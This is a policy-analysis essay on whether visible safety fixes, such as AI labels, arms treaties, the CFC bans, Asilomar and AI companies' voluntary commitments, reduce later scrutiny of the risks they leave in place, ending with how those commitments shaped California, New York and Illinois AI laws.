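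A law requiring AI labels would therefore be a very visible fix that leaves a large risk in place, at least for mass persuasion. These experiments did not test whether legislators who passed such a law would then consider the matter closed. The implied truth effect suggests another danger, this time in AI companies' safety reports. If a report describes tests for biological weapons and hacking, readers may assume that the risks it leaves out are small, even though the company may never have tested for them.

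### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a real AI safety announcement makes people less vigilant. Existing studies provide most of what such an experiment would need.

The Grok restrictions would make a good case, because the Reuters tests, in which 45 of 55 attempts still succeeded, give a known result to compare people's beliefs with. Researchers could randomly assign participants to four groups, all of which would read about the original scandal:

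1. The first group would read nothing more.
2. The second would also read the company's real announcement.
3. The third would read the announcement and an accurate account of what it left out.
4. The fourth would read an unrelated announcement by the same company, to check whether any good news has the same effect.

Participants would then estimate how many of 55 new attempts would still succeed. If people in the second group guessed 10, they would be far too reassured, but if they guessed 45, they would have understood the fix, and any later loss of interest would need another explanation.

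Two weeks later, the researchers would ask an open question about which problems most need attention, before mentioning AI. They would also have participants test AI models themselves. Each could divide 20 test requests among several models, including Grok, and receive a small payment for every failure found. The number of requests sent to Grok would measure scrutiny directly, as reading time did in the experiment on medical students. Some participants should be reporters, legislative staff and regulators, since inspectors were cutting their visits while the public knew little about the 33/50 programme.

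The study would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5% limit on false alarms, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.7 / *d*²

people. An effect as big as the one in the nudge experiments (0.30) needs about 175 people per group, and an effect of 0.10 needs about 1,570. An effect of 0.01, the average that Maki and colleagues found for policy support, would need about 157,000, which is too many to recruit and probably too small an effect to worry about.

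The results would indicate premature closure if the second group expected too few failures and sent Grok fewer requests than the first group, while the third group did neither. If the second group instead tested Grok more than the first, the announcement would have kept people's attention on the problem.

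## Bans and treaties before AI: four histories

Historians can follow a visible fix for decades and see whether anyone returned to the risk it left unresolved. The four questions asked about Grok also apply to the treaty that moved nuclear tests underground, the American ban on spray cans that damaged the ozone layer, the treaty against biological weapons, and the first safety rules for genetic engineering.

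### Nuclear tests go underground

In 1954 American hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen working 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, had appeared in wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes a nationwide scare about fallout. In late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the temporary halt to testing then in effect.

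The nuclear powers first tried to negotiate a ban on all tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, the American and Soviet governments could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. In August 1963 they and Britain settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

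The yearly figures in the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* give these worldwide totals for the five years on either side of 1963:

| Tests worldwide | 1958–1962 | 1964–1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Above ground or under water | 280 | 22 |
| Underground | 88 | 315 |
| Total | 368 | 337 |

France and China, which had not signed the treaty, carried out all 22 later above-ground tests. The treaty therefore gave people who feared fallout most of what they wanted, but the total number of tests fell by only 8%.

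American testing increased after 1963. Boyer notes that the United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, but the earlier period includes a pause of almost three years. The increase also appears when the comparison uses the years leading up to the pause. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) lists 151 tests from 1954 to 1958, when the pause began, and 232 from 1964 to 1968. The pace then slowed, from an average of 43 tests a year in the 1960s to 23 in the 1970s and 17 in the 1980s (Norris and Cochran, *United States Nuclear Tests*, 1994).

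Outsiders also did not know about every test. In December 1993 the American government disclosed 204 tests it had never announced. Independent monitors had already detected 111 of them, mainly from earthquake records, but the public had not known about the other 93.

### Why Americans stopped talking about nuclear war

The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% in 1965. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons after 1963. The Student Peace Union's conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

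Public concern about nuclear war probably lasted longer than public attention to it. When a power failure blacked out the north-eastern United States in November 1965, many people quickly concluded that a nuclear war had started.

The weapons themselves became more dangerous in these years. The United States, for example, developed missiles that could carry up to sixteen warheads, each aimed at a different target. Boyer gives five reasons why the public nevertheless paid so little attention until the late 1970s:

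1. The risk seemed smaller. The 1963 treaty and later agreements gave an appearance of progress, and relations between the superpowers had improved.
2. The danger became less vivid. Underground tests produced no mushroom clouds for television and much less fallout.
3. Officials promoted nuclear power so enthusiastically that the "peaceful atom" partly displaced the bomb in people's minds.
4. Nuclear strategy became a specialist subject, and its main theory, deterrence, was reassuring. It held that neither side would attack if both could destroy the other in return.
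5. The Vietnam War absorbed the energy of protesters, and a new generation of radicals thought little of the older campaign against the bomb.

Only the first reason could be premature closure, and Boyer accepted that people had some rational basis for fearing war less. The second also follows from the treaty, but it resembles the loss of interest that Downs observed when riots disappeared from television, which could happen without anyone feeling reassured.

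Vietnam was not the main cause at first. The major escalation there came in February 1965, but Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was already writing in January 1964 that attention had moved elsewhere. He blamed the end of the Cuban missile crisis, the treaty and the signs of better relations with Moscow. Vietnam probably explains why attention stayed low, since 63% of people in a 1969 poll named it among the country's most important problems and only 2% named nuclear war.

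The polls cannot show how much the treaty contributed, because the first two figures are six years apart. Activists' words are better evidence. Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student organisation, cited the treaty in a 1963 manifesto as a sign that the government wanted to avoid nuclear war, and concentrated on other causes. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* reports that many activists, like the general public, believed the treaty and the thaw had ended the nuclear crisis. Other activists were exhausted. Reassuring campaigners mattered more than reassuring the average voter, because campaigners had been doing much of the work of keeping public attention on the issue.

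This supports the claim that the treaty reduced later scrutiny, but it is much more doubtful that people would have been safer without the treaty. Negotiations for a full ban had already failed, and a larger American protest movement might not have changed the Soviet position on inspections. The treaty also greatly reduced fallout, which was already harming people. The physicist Bernard Feld, whom Boyer quotes, thought in 1975 that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

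Diplomats returned to the subject while the public was largely silent. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Countries completed a treaty against all tests in 1996, 33 years after the partial ban. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the 1996 treaty has still not entered into force because nine key states have not ratified it, but it has helped establish a strong norm against testing.

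### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foam and solvents, but about half of the CFCs used worldwide went into spray cans. The US National Academy of Sciences upheld the theory in 1976, and in 1978 American agencies banned CFCs as propellants in most sprays.

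The ban let companies keep using CFCs as solvents and active ingredients even in spray cans, according to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). It also didn't cover refrigeration, air conditioning or foam.

Much of the fall in CFC releases from aerosols came before the ban. The EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) reports that they fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, a drop of 41%. Many producers had already switched to other gases or to mechanical pumps. They may have been responding to customers' alarm, to the expected ban or to lower costs, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to the ban.

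The White House's *Environmental Quality* records that bans in the United States and several other countries temporarily reduced demand for CFCs, but that global production began to climb again as industry found new applications. Suppose, for illustration, that a country uses 50 units of CFCs in sprays and 50 in everything else. A ban on sprays cuts the total to 50, but if the other uses grow by 7% a year, the total is back at 100 in about ten years.

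Rising production does not prove that the ban had made people complacent. American regulators knew that the ban left out some uses of CFCs. They held a public meeting on those uses in October 1977, before they issued the ban, and scheduled another for February 1978. They may have gone no further because CFCs were harder to replace in those uses, because scientists still disagreed about the size of the danger, or because no American agency could control production abroad. A fall in public pressure could also have contributed.

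Governments also returned to the problem before scientists reported the ozone hole. By 1985, growing production and new scientific evidence had led 22 nations to negotiate the Vienna Convention, which promoted research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Countries adopted it in March, two months before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The hole therefore cannot explain why the negotiations began, although it probably helped countries agree on limits so soon afterwards.

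### How the Montreal Protocol became stricter

Those limits came in September 1987 with the Montreal Protocol. The United States and 22 other countries promised to cut production and imports of certain CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1998. They also agreed to freeze production in 1992 of halons, ozone-destroying chemicals used in fire extinguishers. CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades, so halving production would have slowed their build-up without ending it.

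The protocol's first targets were weak, but its members had agreed in advance to reconsider them. Article 6 required an assessment of the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Each assessment works as follows:

1. At least a year beforehand, the member countries convene panels of experts. Separate panels study the ozone layer itself, the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals.
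2. The panels report their conclusions to all the members.
3. The members decide whether to change the limits. They can tighten the limits on a chemical that the protocol already covers through an "adjustment", which binds every member without a new round of ratification. If they cannot reach consensus, a large majority is enough.

Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

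In London in 1990, the members agreed to end CFC production almost entirely by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. The podcast Your Planet, Your Health calls this process "start and strengthen". The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2002) reported that the world used a record 10 billion-plus aerosol products in 2001, but that less than 1% of those produced that year contained CFCs.

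The stricter limits had other causes besides the schedule. After 1987 scientists found much stronger evidence that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and companies developed substitutes that made it cheaper to stop using CFCs. Members might have met again even if they had not been required to, but the schedule guaranteed that the evidence would reach people who could change the rules, on a known date, whether or not the public was still interested. The adjustment procedure also helped, because governments did not have to win a new vote at home every time the science changed.

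Researchers kept checking after the production bans took effect. In 2018 they noticed that the concentration of one chemical, CFC-11, had stopped falling. According to NASA, they traced new emissions to eastern China, then found that the increase had been short-lived and should not significantly delay the ozone layer's recovery. They could do this because CFCs mix into the air, where scientists in other countries can measure them.

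### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

A secret weapons laboratory is much harder to detect from abroad. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and transfer of biological weapons, but it has no system for checking that countries comply.

General fear of biological weapons, rather than a recent disaster, led to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States announced the end of its offensive programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that the British draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the text the Americans and Soviets negotiated contained neither.

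At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme, months before signing the convention that banned such weapons. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, not counting a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some plants were kept in reserve, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Western governments had a major breakthrough in October 1989, when the director of one of the main institutes defected to Britain.

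The expansion came before the treaty, so the treaty could not have caused the Soviet decision by making other countries less watchful. It could still have helped the programme stay hidden if Western officials looked less carefully after 1972. Leitenberg instead attributes the long concealment to "decades of deception and blatant lying". Secrecy was strict even inside the programme, where managers at Biopreparat, its supposedly civilian branch, were not cleared to learn about high-level decisions.

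Western governments also questioned whether the Soviet Union was complying with the convention. In March 1980, at the convention's scheduled five-year review conference, the United States asked Moscow about a deadly anthrax outbreak the year before in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and other countries could not settle the question because they had no right to inspect the site. Years later, the Russian government acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

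Knowing about the Soviet biological weapons programme was not enough to end it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet leadership as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but kept the military officials who had run it. In 2014, Leitenberg wrote that three Russian military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

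Secrecy and the lack of inspections can therefore explain the delay even if vigilance never fell. To show that the treaty made the delay longer, historians would need different evidence, such as cuts after 1972 in the number of analysts studying Soviet biology, or memos in which officials dismissed a warning because Moscow had signed. The strong claim looks even weaker, because without the treaty the Soviet Union could have run the same programme legally, and other governments would have had less basis for demanding that it stop.

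### Genetic engineering after Asilomar

While the Soviet programme was applying molecular genetics to weapons, scientists in the West worried that the same techniques could cause an accident. In the early 1970s, researchers first made recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from two sources. Soon afterwards, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for an international moratorium, as The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* recounts. The main fear, according to the researcher Katja Grace, was that experiments would produce new disease-causing organisms. Gut bacteria that cause cancer were a prominent example.

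In February 1975 a group of mostly scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They ended the moratorium and drew up safety guidelines that matched precautions to each experiment's estimated danger. The riskiest work required special laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's medical research, issued official guidelines based on the meeting.

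The dispute grew after Asilomar before it subsided. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during these years, titled his memoir's chapter on the meeting "the End of the Beginning". Later chapters follow the controversy into Congress in 1977 and describe it as winding down only between 1979 and 1981. Scientists may have helped bring the risk to politicians' attention by asking for a moratorium and inviting journalists to the meeting.

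During those years researchers tested whether the danger was real. In one NIH experiment, they put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into gut bacteria and then exposed mice to the bacteria. The results, published in 1979, suggested that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages as such evidence accumulated.

Later evidence supports ending the controversy over the danger that had caused the alarm. No recombinant organism is known to have escaped from a laboratory and caused the kind of epidemic people feared. The guidelines may have helped prevent one, but the polyoma experiment suggests that the original fear was exaggerated. The timing also suggests that the controversy didn't end too early, because it wound down as researchers were testing the hazard.

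The guidelines did much less to address the dangers of genetic engineering in general. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia says Asilomar was meant to manage the risk that researchers would create harmful organisms unintentionally. Deliberate misuse was a separate problem, and the Soviet Union already had a secret programme to pursue it. American laboratory rules could not have stopped that programme, so this is not really a failure of the guidelines. But anyone who concluded from them that scientists had made genetic engineering safe would have been wrong about a very large risk.

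### What brought people back to the remaining risk

| Measure | What it left out | Duty to look again | What reopened the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Underground tests and growing arsenals | None | Further diplomacy, then new protests from the late 1970s |
| US aerosol ban, 1978 | Other uses of CFCs, and other countries | No fixed date | Rising production and new evidence, then the ozone hole |
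| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | About half of CFC production | Assessment at least every four years | Scheduled assessments and stronger evidence |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Inspections | A review conference that could not inspect | A defector in 1989 |
| Asilomar and the NIH guidelines, 1975–1976 | Deliberate misuse | An NIH committee that kept revising the rules | Experiments, which led to looser rules |

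Scheduled review worked best where reviewers had independent information and the power to change the rules, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did. The countries that met in 1980 to review the Biological Weapons Convention had to rely on Soviet answers about Soviet laboratories, so more meetings would not have helped much. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code had a similar weakness until it required outside certification.

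A good review can also loosen a rule. The NIH relaxed its guidelines after tests suggested that they were stricter than necessary. Companies and researchers may accept a cautious first rule more readily if they expect reviewers to remove it when the evidence improves. But a review could go wrong if the people bound by the rule supplied all the evidence, because they would have an incentive to report that the rule was no longer needed.

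The interval between reviews has to suit the risk. Four years was reasonable for chemicals that build up over decades. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time, so AI rules would need review more often, or whenever a developer trained a much more capable model.

### What four famous cases cannot prove

These cases cannot show how often a visible fix leads to neglect, because their outcomes are already known and are part of the reason people remember them. Suppose that 10 out of 100 fixes lead to neglect. A writer who picks two well-known failures and two well-known successes will find neglect in half of the cases, and would find the same if the true number were 90. Well-known cases also leave out both extremes, because people rarely write histories of fixes that quietly solved small problems or of risks that everybody forgot and has not yet noticed again.

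The cases are also too different to isolate the effect of scheduled review. The Montreal Protocol required regular assessments, but CFCs were also easy to measure, relatively few companies made them, and substitutes became available. Biological weapons were developed in secret, and powerful parts of the Soviet military wanted to keep them. Any of these differences could explain why one treaty became stricter while the other failed to stop a huge illegal programme.

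The four histories can disprove claims about what always happens. Montreal shows that a weak first measure does not always prevent stronger ones, and Asilomar shows that people sometimes stop worrying for good reasons.

To estimate how much a review clause helps, researchers would have to choose treaties without looking at the results. They could take every arms control and environmental treaty from 1960 to 1990, record which ones required a review and what information the reviewers would receive, and measure how long countries took to adopt a stronger rule. Even then, governments that already intended to strengthen a treaty might be the most likely to include a review clause. The best comparison would be among treaties whose negotiators wanted a review clause equally badly but did not all get one.

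## AI companies' voluntary commitments and what became of them

Like the Biological Weapons Convention, AI companies' early safety promises gave outsiders no right to check compliance. Google and Anthropic later dropped important parts of theirs. Other promises survived, and three American states have since turned some of them into law.

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google published its AI principles in 2018 after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract with the US Department of Defense. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) recounts that Google did not renew the contract. Google also published a list of "AI applications we will not pursue", which included weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

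Nobody outside Google could enforce the pledge, and the company deleted it on 4 February 2025. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that this came just weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. The new principles mention human rights only as something the company's due diligence should "align with". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called that reference almost meaningless.

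### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed a year later. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and label AI-generated pictures and sound. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The commitments were a stopgap, at least on paper, because the companies intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

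The White House created no way to check whether companies kept their commitments. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

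The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple got 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored more than two thirds.) They did best on labelling, at 92%, partly because companies that made no pictures or sound got full marks. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

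A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, not that a company broke a commitment. Companies had promised to report publicly on only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some of the scoring was generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

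The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but they had commercial reasons to do that anyway. German industry had similarly promised cuts in emissions that it had mostly already made. Wang and colleagues suggested requiring companies to report, six months after making a commitment, what they did because of it.

One result does suggest more scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US government's AI Safety Institute test their models. They were the only two of the 16 companies to meet the indicator for sharing information with the government.

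### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework that defined when a risk became intolerable. According to the law firm Freshfields, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. They were to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that other companies joined later.

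Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise but said it would need formal regulation behind it.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the published frameworks, which include those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve, so at least four signatories had not published one. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. They accepted that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

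Wang and colleagues had assessed whether companies kept their promises, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how good the promises were. Anthropic scored 80% on the first assessment and 34% on the second. The scores are not directly comparable because the assessments cover different promises, but a company can keep most of its promises even if it promised too little.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

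Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. If it could not do so in time, it would pause training. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

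Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched these filters on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards but turned several of the stronger ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a list of non-binding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models.

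Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also complained that government had been slow to act, and that its own tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

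The commitment had been weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think that many people took the pause to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. This is a clear example of people believing that a visible fix covers more than it does, but nobody surveyed them or measured whether they checked the company less as a result.

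Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's change at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought it was better for the company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not keep, and they valued the new risk reports. But they objected that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work, and feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

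In Maxwell and colleagues' model of self-regulation, companies restrain themselves to avoid a law and cannot lift the restraints afterwards, whereas AI companies can. Google and Anthropic both withdrew their promises after the threat of federal regulation had receded. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that an executive order of January 2025 revoked federal AI safety requirements. The timing fits the model's premise that companies restrain themselves to avoid a law, but competition had also become fiercer, and that alone may have led them to withdraw.

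### Who noticed

Anthropic announced its own withdrawal, but Google did not draw attention to the deletion in the blog post it published that day (Bicheno, 2025, *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*). When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to a post that did not mention the old promises (The Star, 2025, *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes*). Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) still reported the deletion the same day, using earlier screenshots of the page. *The Wall Street Journal* and even a computer games magazine covered Anthropic's change.

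People seem to have paid much less attention to promises while they were in force. On the day of the Seoul announcement, Stein-Perlman complained in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024) that almost nobody looked at what the existing frameworks said or whether companies followed them, and that people mostly discussed which companies had a safety plan. That is what one would expect if having a plan was enough to reassure people. But this is one observer's impression, and long technical documents rarely find many readers anyway.

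Some outsiders did check whether companies kept their commitments. A year after the White House commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. A public promise gives reporters and researchers a standard to compare a company's conduct against, and it is news when the company withdraws the promise. Google's openness to weapons work in 2025 would have been much harder to report as a change if the company had never ruled it out.

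Neither promise was restored after people noticed it was gone, but Anthropic did lose some trust. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and some concluded that such promises from AI companies are worthless. Those people will probably find the next promise less reassuring.

### The fight over SB 1047

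The dispute over California's SB 1047 is direct evidence that lobbyists use voluntary commitments to argue against laws. The bill would have made developers of advanced models submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled.

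In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), business groups urged legislators to vote against the bill. They wanted a national approach and wrote that many of their members had signed the White House commitments for that reason. After the bill passed, the Chamber and other business groups made the same argument to Governor Gavin Newsom in their *Request for Veto* (2024). However, they wrote much more about liability, compliance costs and the danger of driving AI companies out of California than about the commitments.

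Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 without mentioning the companies' promises. Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The safety work he cited as a reason for confidence was official, such as guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. Lobbyists had offered the companies' promises as a reason not to legislate, but there is no sign that the promises persuaded him.

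The bill's supporters cited the same promises. In a press release that Longterm Wiki reproduces, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the bill asked large developers "to do what they've already committed to doing". In *Setting the Record Straight*, the campaign for the bill responded to opponents' claim that the requirements were not yet possible by saying that many leading companies had already agreed to them.

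In their request for a veto, the business groups had also offered to support something like the voluntary commitments in "an Executive Order or bill next year". Wiener introduced a much milder bill, SB 53, in 2025. The Chamber and two of the other groups opposed it unless it was amended, and a fourth, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it outright, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest amendments, according to the same analysis. Still, their opposition suggests the offer was at least partly a way to delay.

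OpenAI proposed a more direct exchange in August 2025, when its chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with state law if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). SB 53 as passed allows much less. Officials may accept a federal standard in place of California's incident-reporting rules, but only if it is about as strict or stricter. A company that chooses this route and then misses the standard breaks state law.

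### From promises to laws

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the weakness of the voluntary promises as a reason for the law. It states that major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* describes SB 53 as a bill that "codifies these voluntary commitments".

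New York then passed the RAISE Act, which uses the same language as SB 53 in its rules on safety frameworks, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois's SB 315 generally follows both laws. The main duties in all three laws apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

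Some promised practices became law and others did not:

| What companies promised | Where | What happened to it in state law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | Seoul | Required by all three laws |
| Protect model weights | White House | The framework must describe how |
| Report publicly on a model's risks and uses | White House | Required when a company releases a model |
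| Let outsiders test models | White House | Companies must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| Stop if risks are too high | Seoul, Anthropic | No general rule |
| Label AI-generated pictures and sound | White House | Not in SB 53 |
| Build no AI weapons | Google | SB 53 exempts lawful federal activity |

In the European Union, the AI Act sets binding duties for developers, and the safety chapter of its code of practice explains how to meet them. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for both these rules and the American ones. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the Act. According to Wiener's office, developers in Europe disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires developers to publish a less detailed version.

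### Deadlines, fines and audits

Unlike the promises, the state laws make companies report by fixed deadlines:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
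| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year |

SB 53's fines are small. For any company subject to them, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. Such companies may worry more about bad publicity or a lawsuit.

The laws also require people to reassess the risk even when there is no alarm. In California, companies must review their frameworks every year, and they must publish and explain any important change within 30 days. This should make it harder to change a framework quietly, a practice that *Silent Revision* (2026) investigates. From 2027, the state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary of incidents, and another department must advise each year on whether the law still covers the right models and companies. New York's new oversight office must report from 2028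 and may recommend changes to the law. It can also issue some new reporting rules, which brings it closer to the members of the Montreal Protocol, who could tighten their own limits.

Most of the information will still come from the companies. The exception is Illinois, where an independent auditor must check each year whether a developer is obeying the law, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the report. Earlier drafts of New York's law also required an audit, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The chemical industry took about sixteen years to make outside checks of its Responsible Care code compulsory. The first compulsory AI audits will come four and a half years after the White House commitments, but only because a state required them.

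An audit can leave a large risk in place. In *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Scott Wisor, an advocate who helped shape the Illinois law, said that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release something dangerous. TechNet, an industry group, objected that without national standards auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements. Both could be right, in which case a clean audit report might reassure people more than it should.

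Under SB 53, a company can face fines for breaking its own framework, so the law can make a voluntary promise enforceable. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The company gave other reasons, and it has a separate document for complying with the law, so the timing may be a coincidence. Other developers will face the same incentive whenever they revise their frameworks.

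### Did the promises lead to the laws?

The companies' promises influenced what the laws contain more than whether they were passed. Legislators took the idea of a published safety framework from companies that already used one, as Anthropic had hoped from the start. Company support also made the laws easier to pass. Anthropic backed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed SB 315, which passed the Illinois House unanimously.

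People in California and the EU wanted AI laws for reasons that did not depend on what companies had promised. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, months before the Seoul frameworks were due, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of these promises except Google's. In California, Newsom's veto of SB 1047 also helped lead to SB 53, because he then appointed the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 follows. In a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office after the veto, one of SB 1047's sponsors said the bill had "inspired a national movement".

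New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California's law, so their laws mostly show that one successful law can spread. The three state laws therefore should not count as three separate successes for voluntary commitments.

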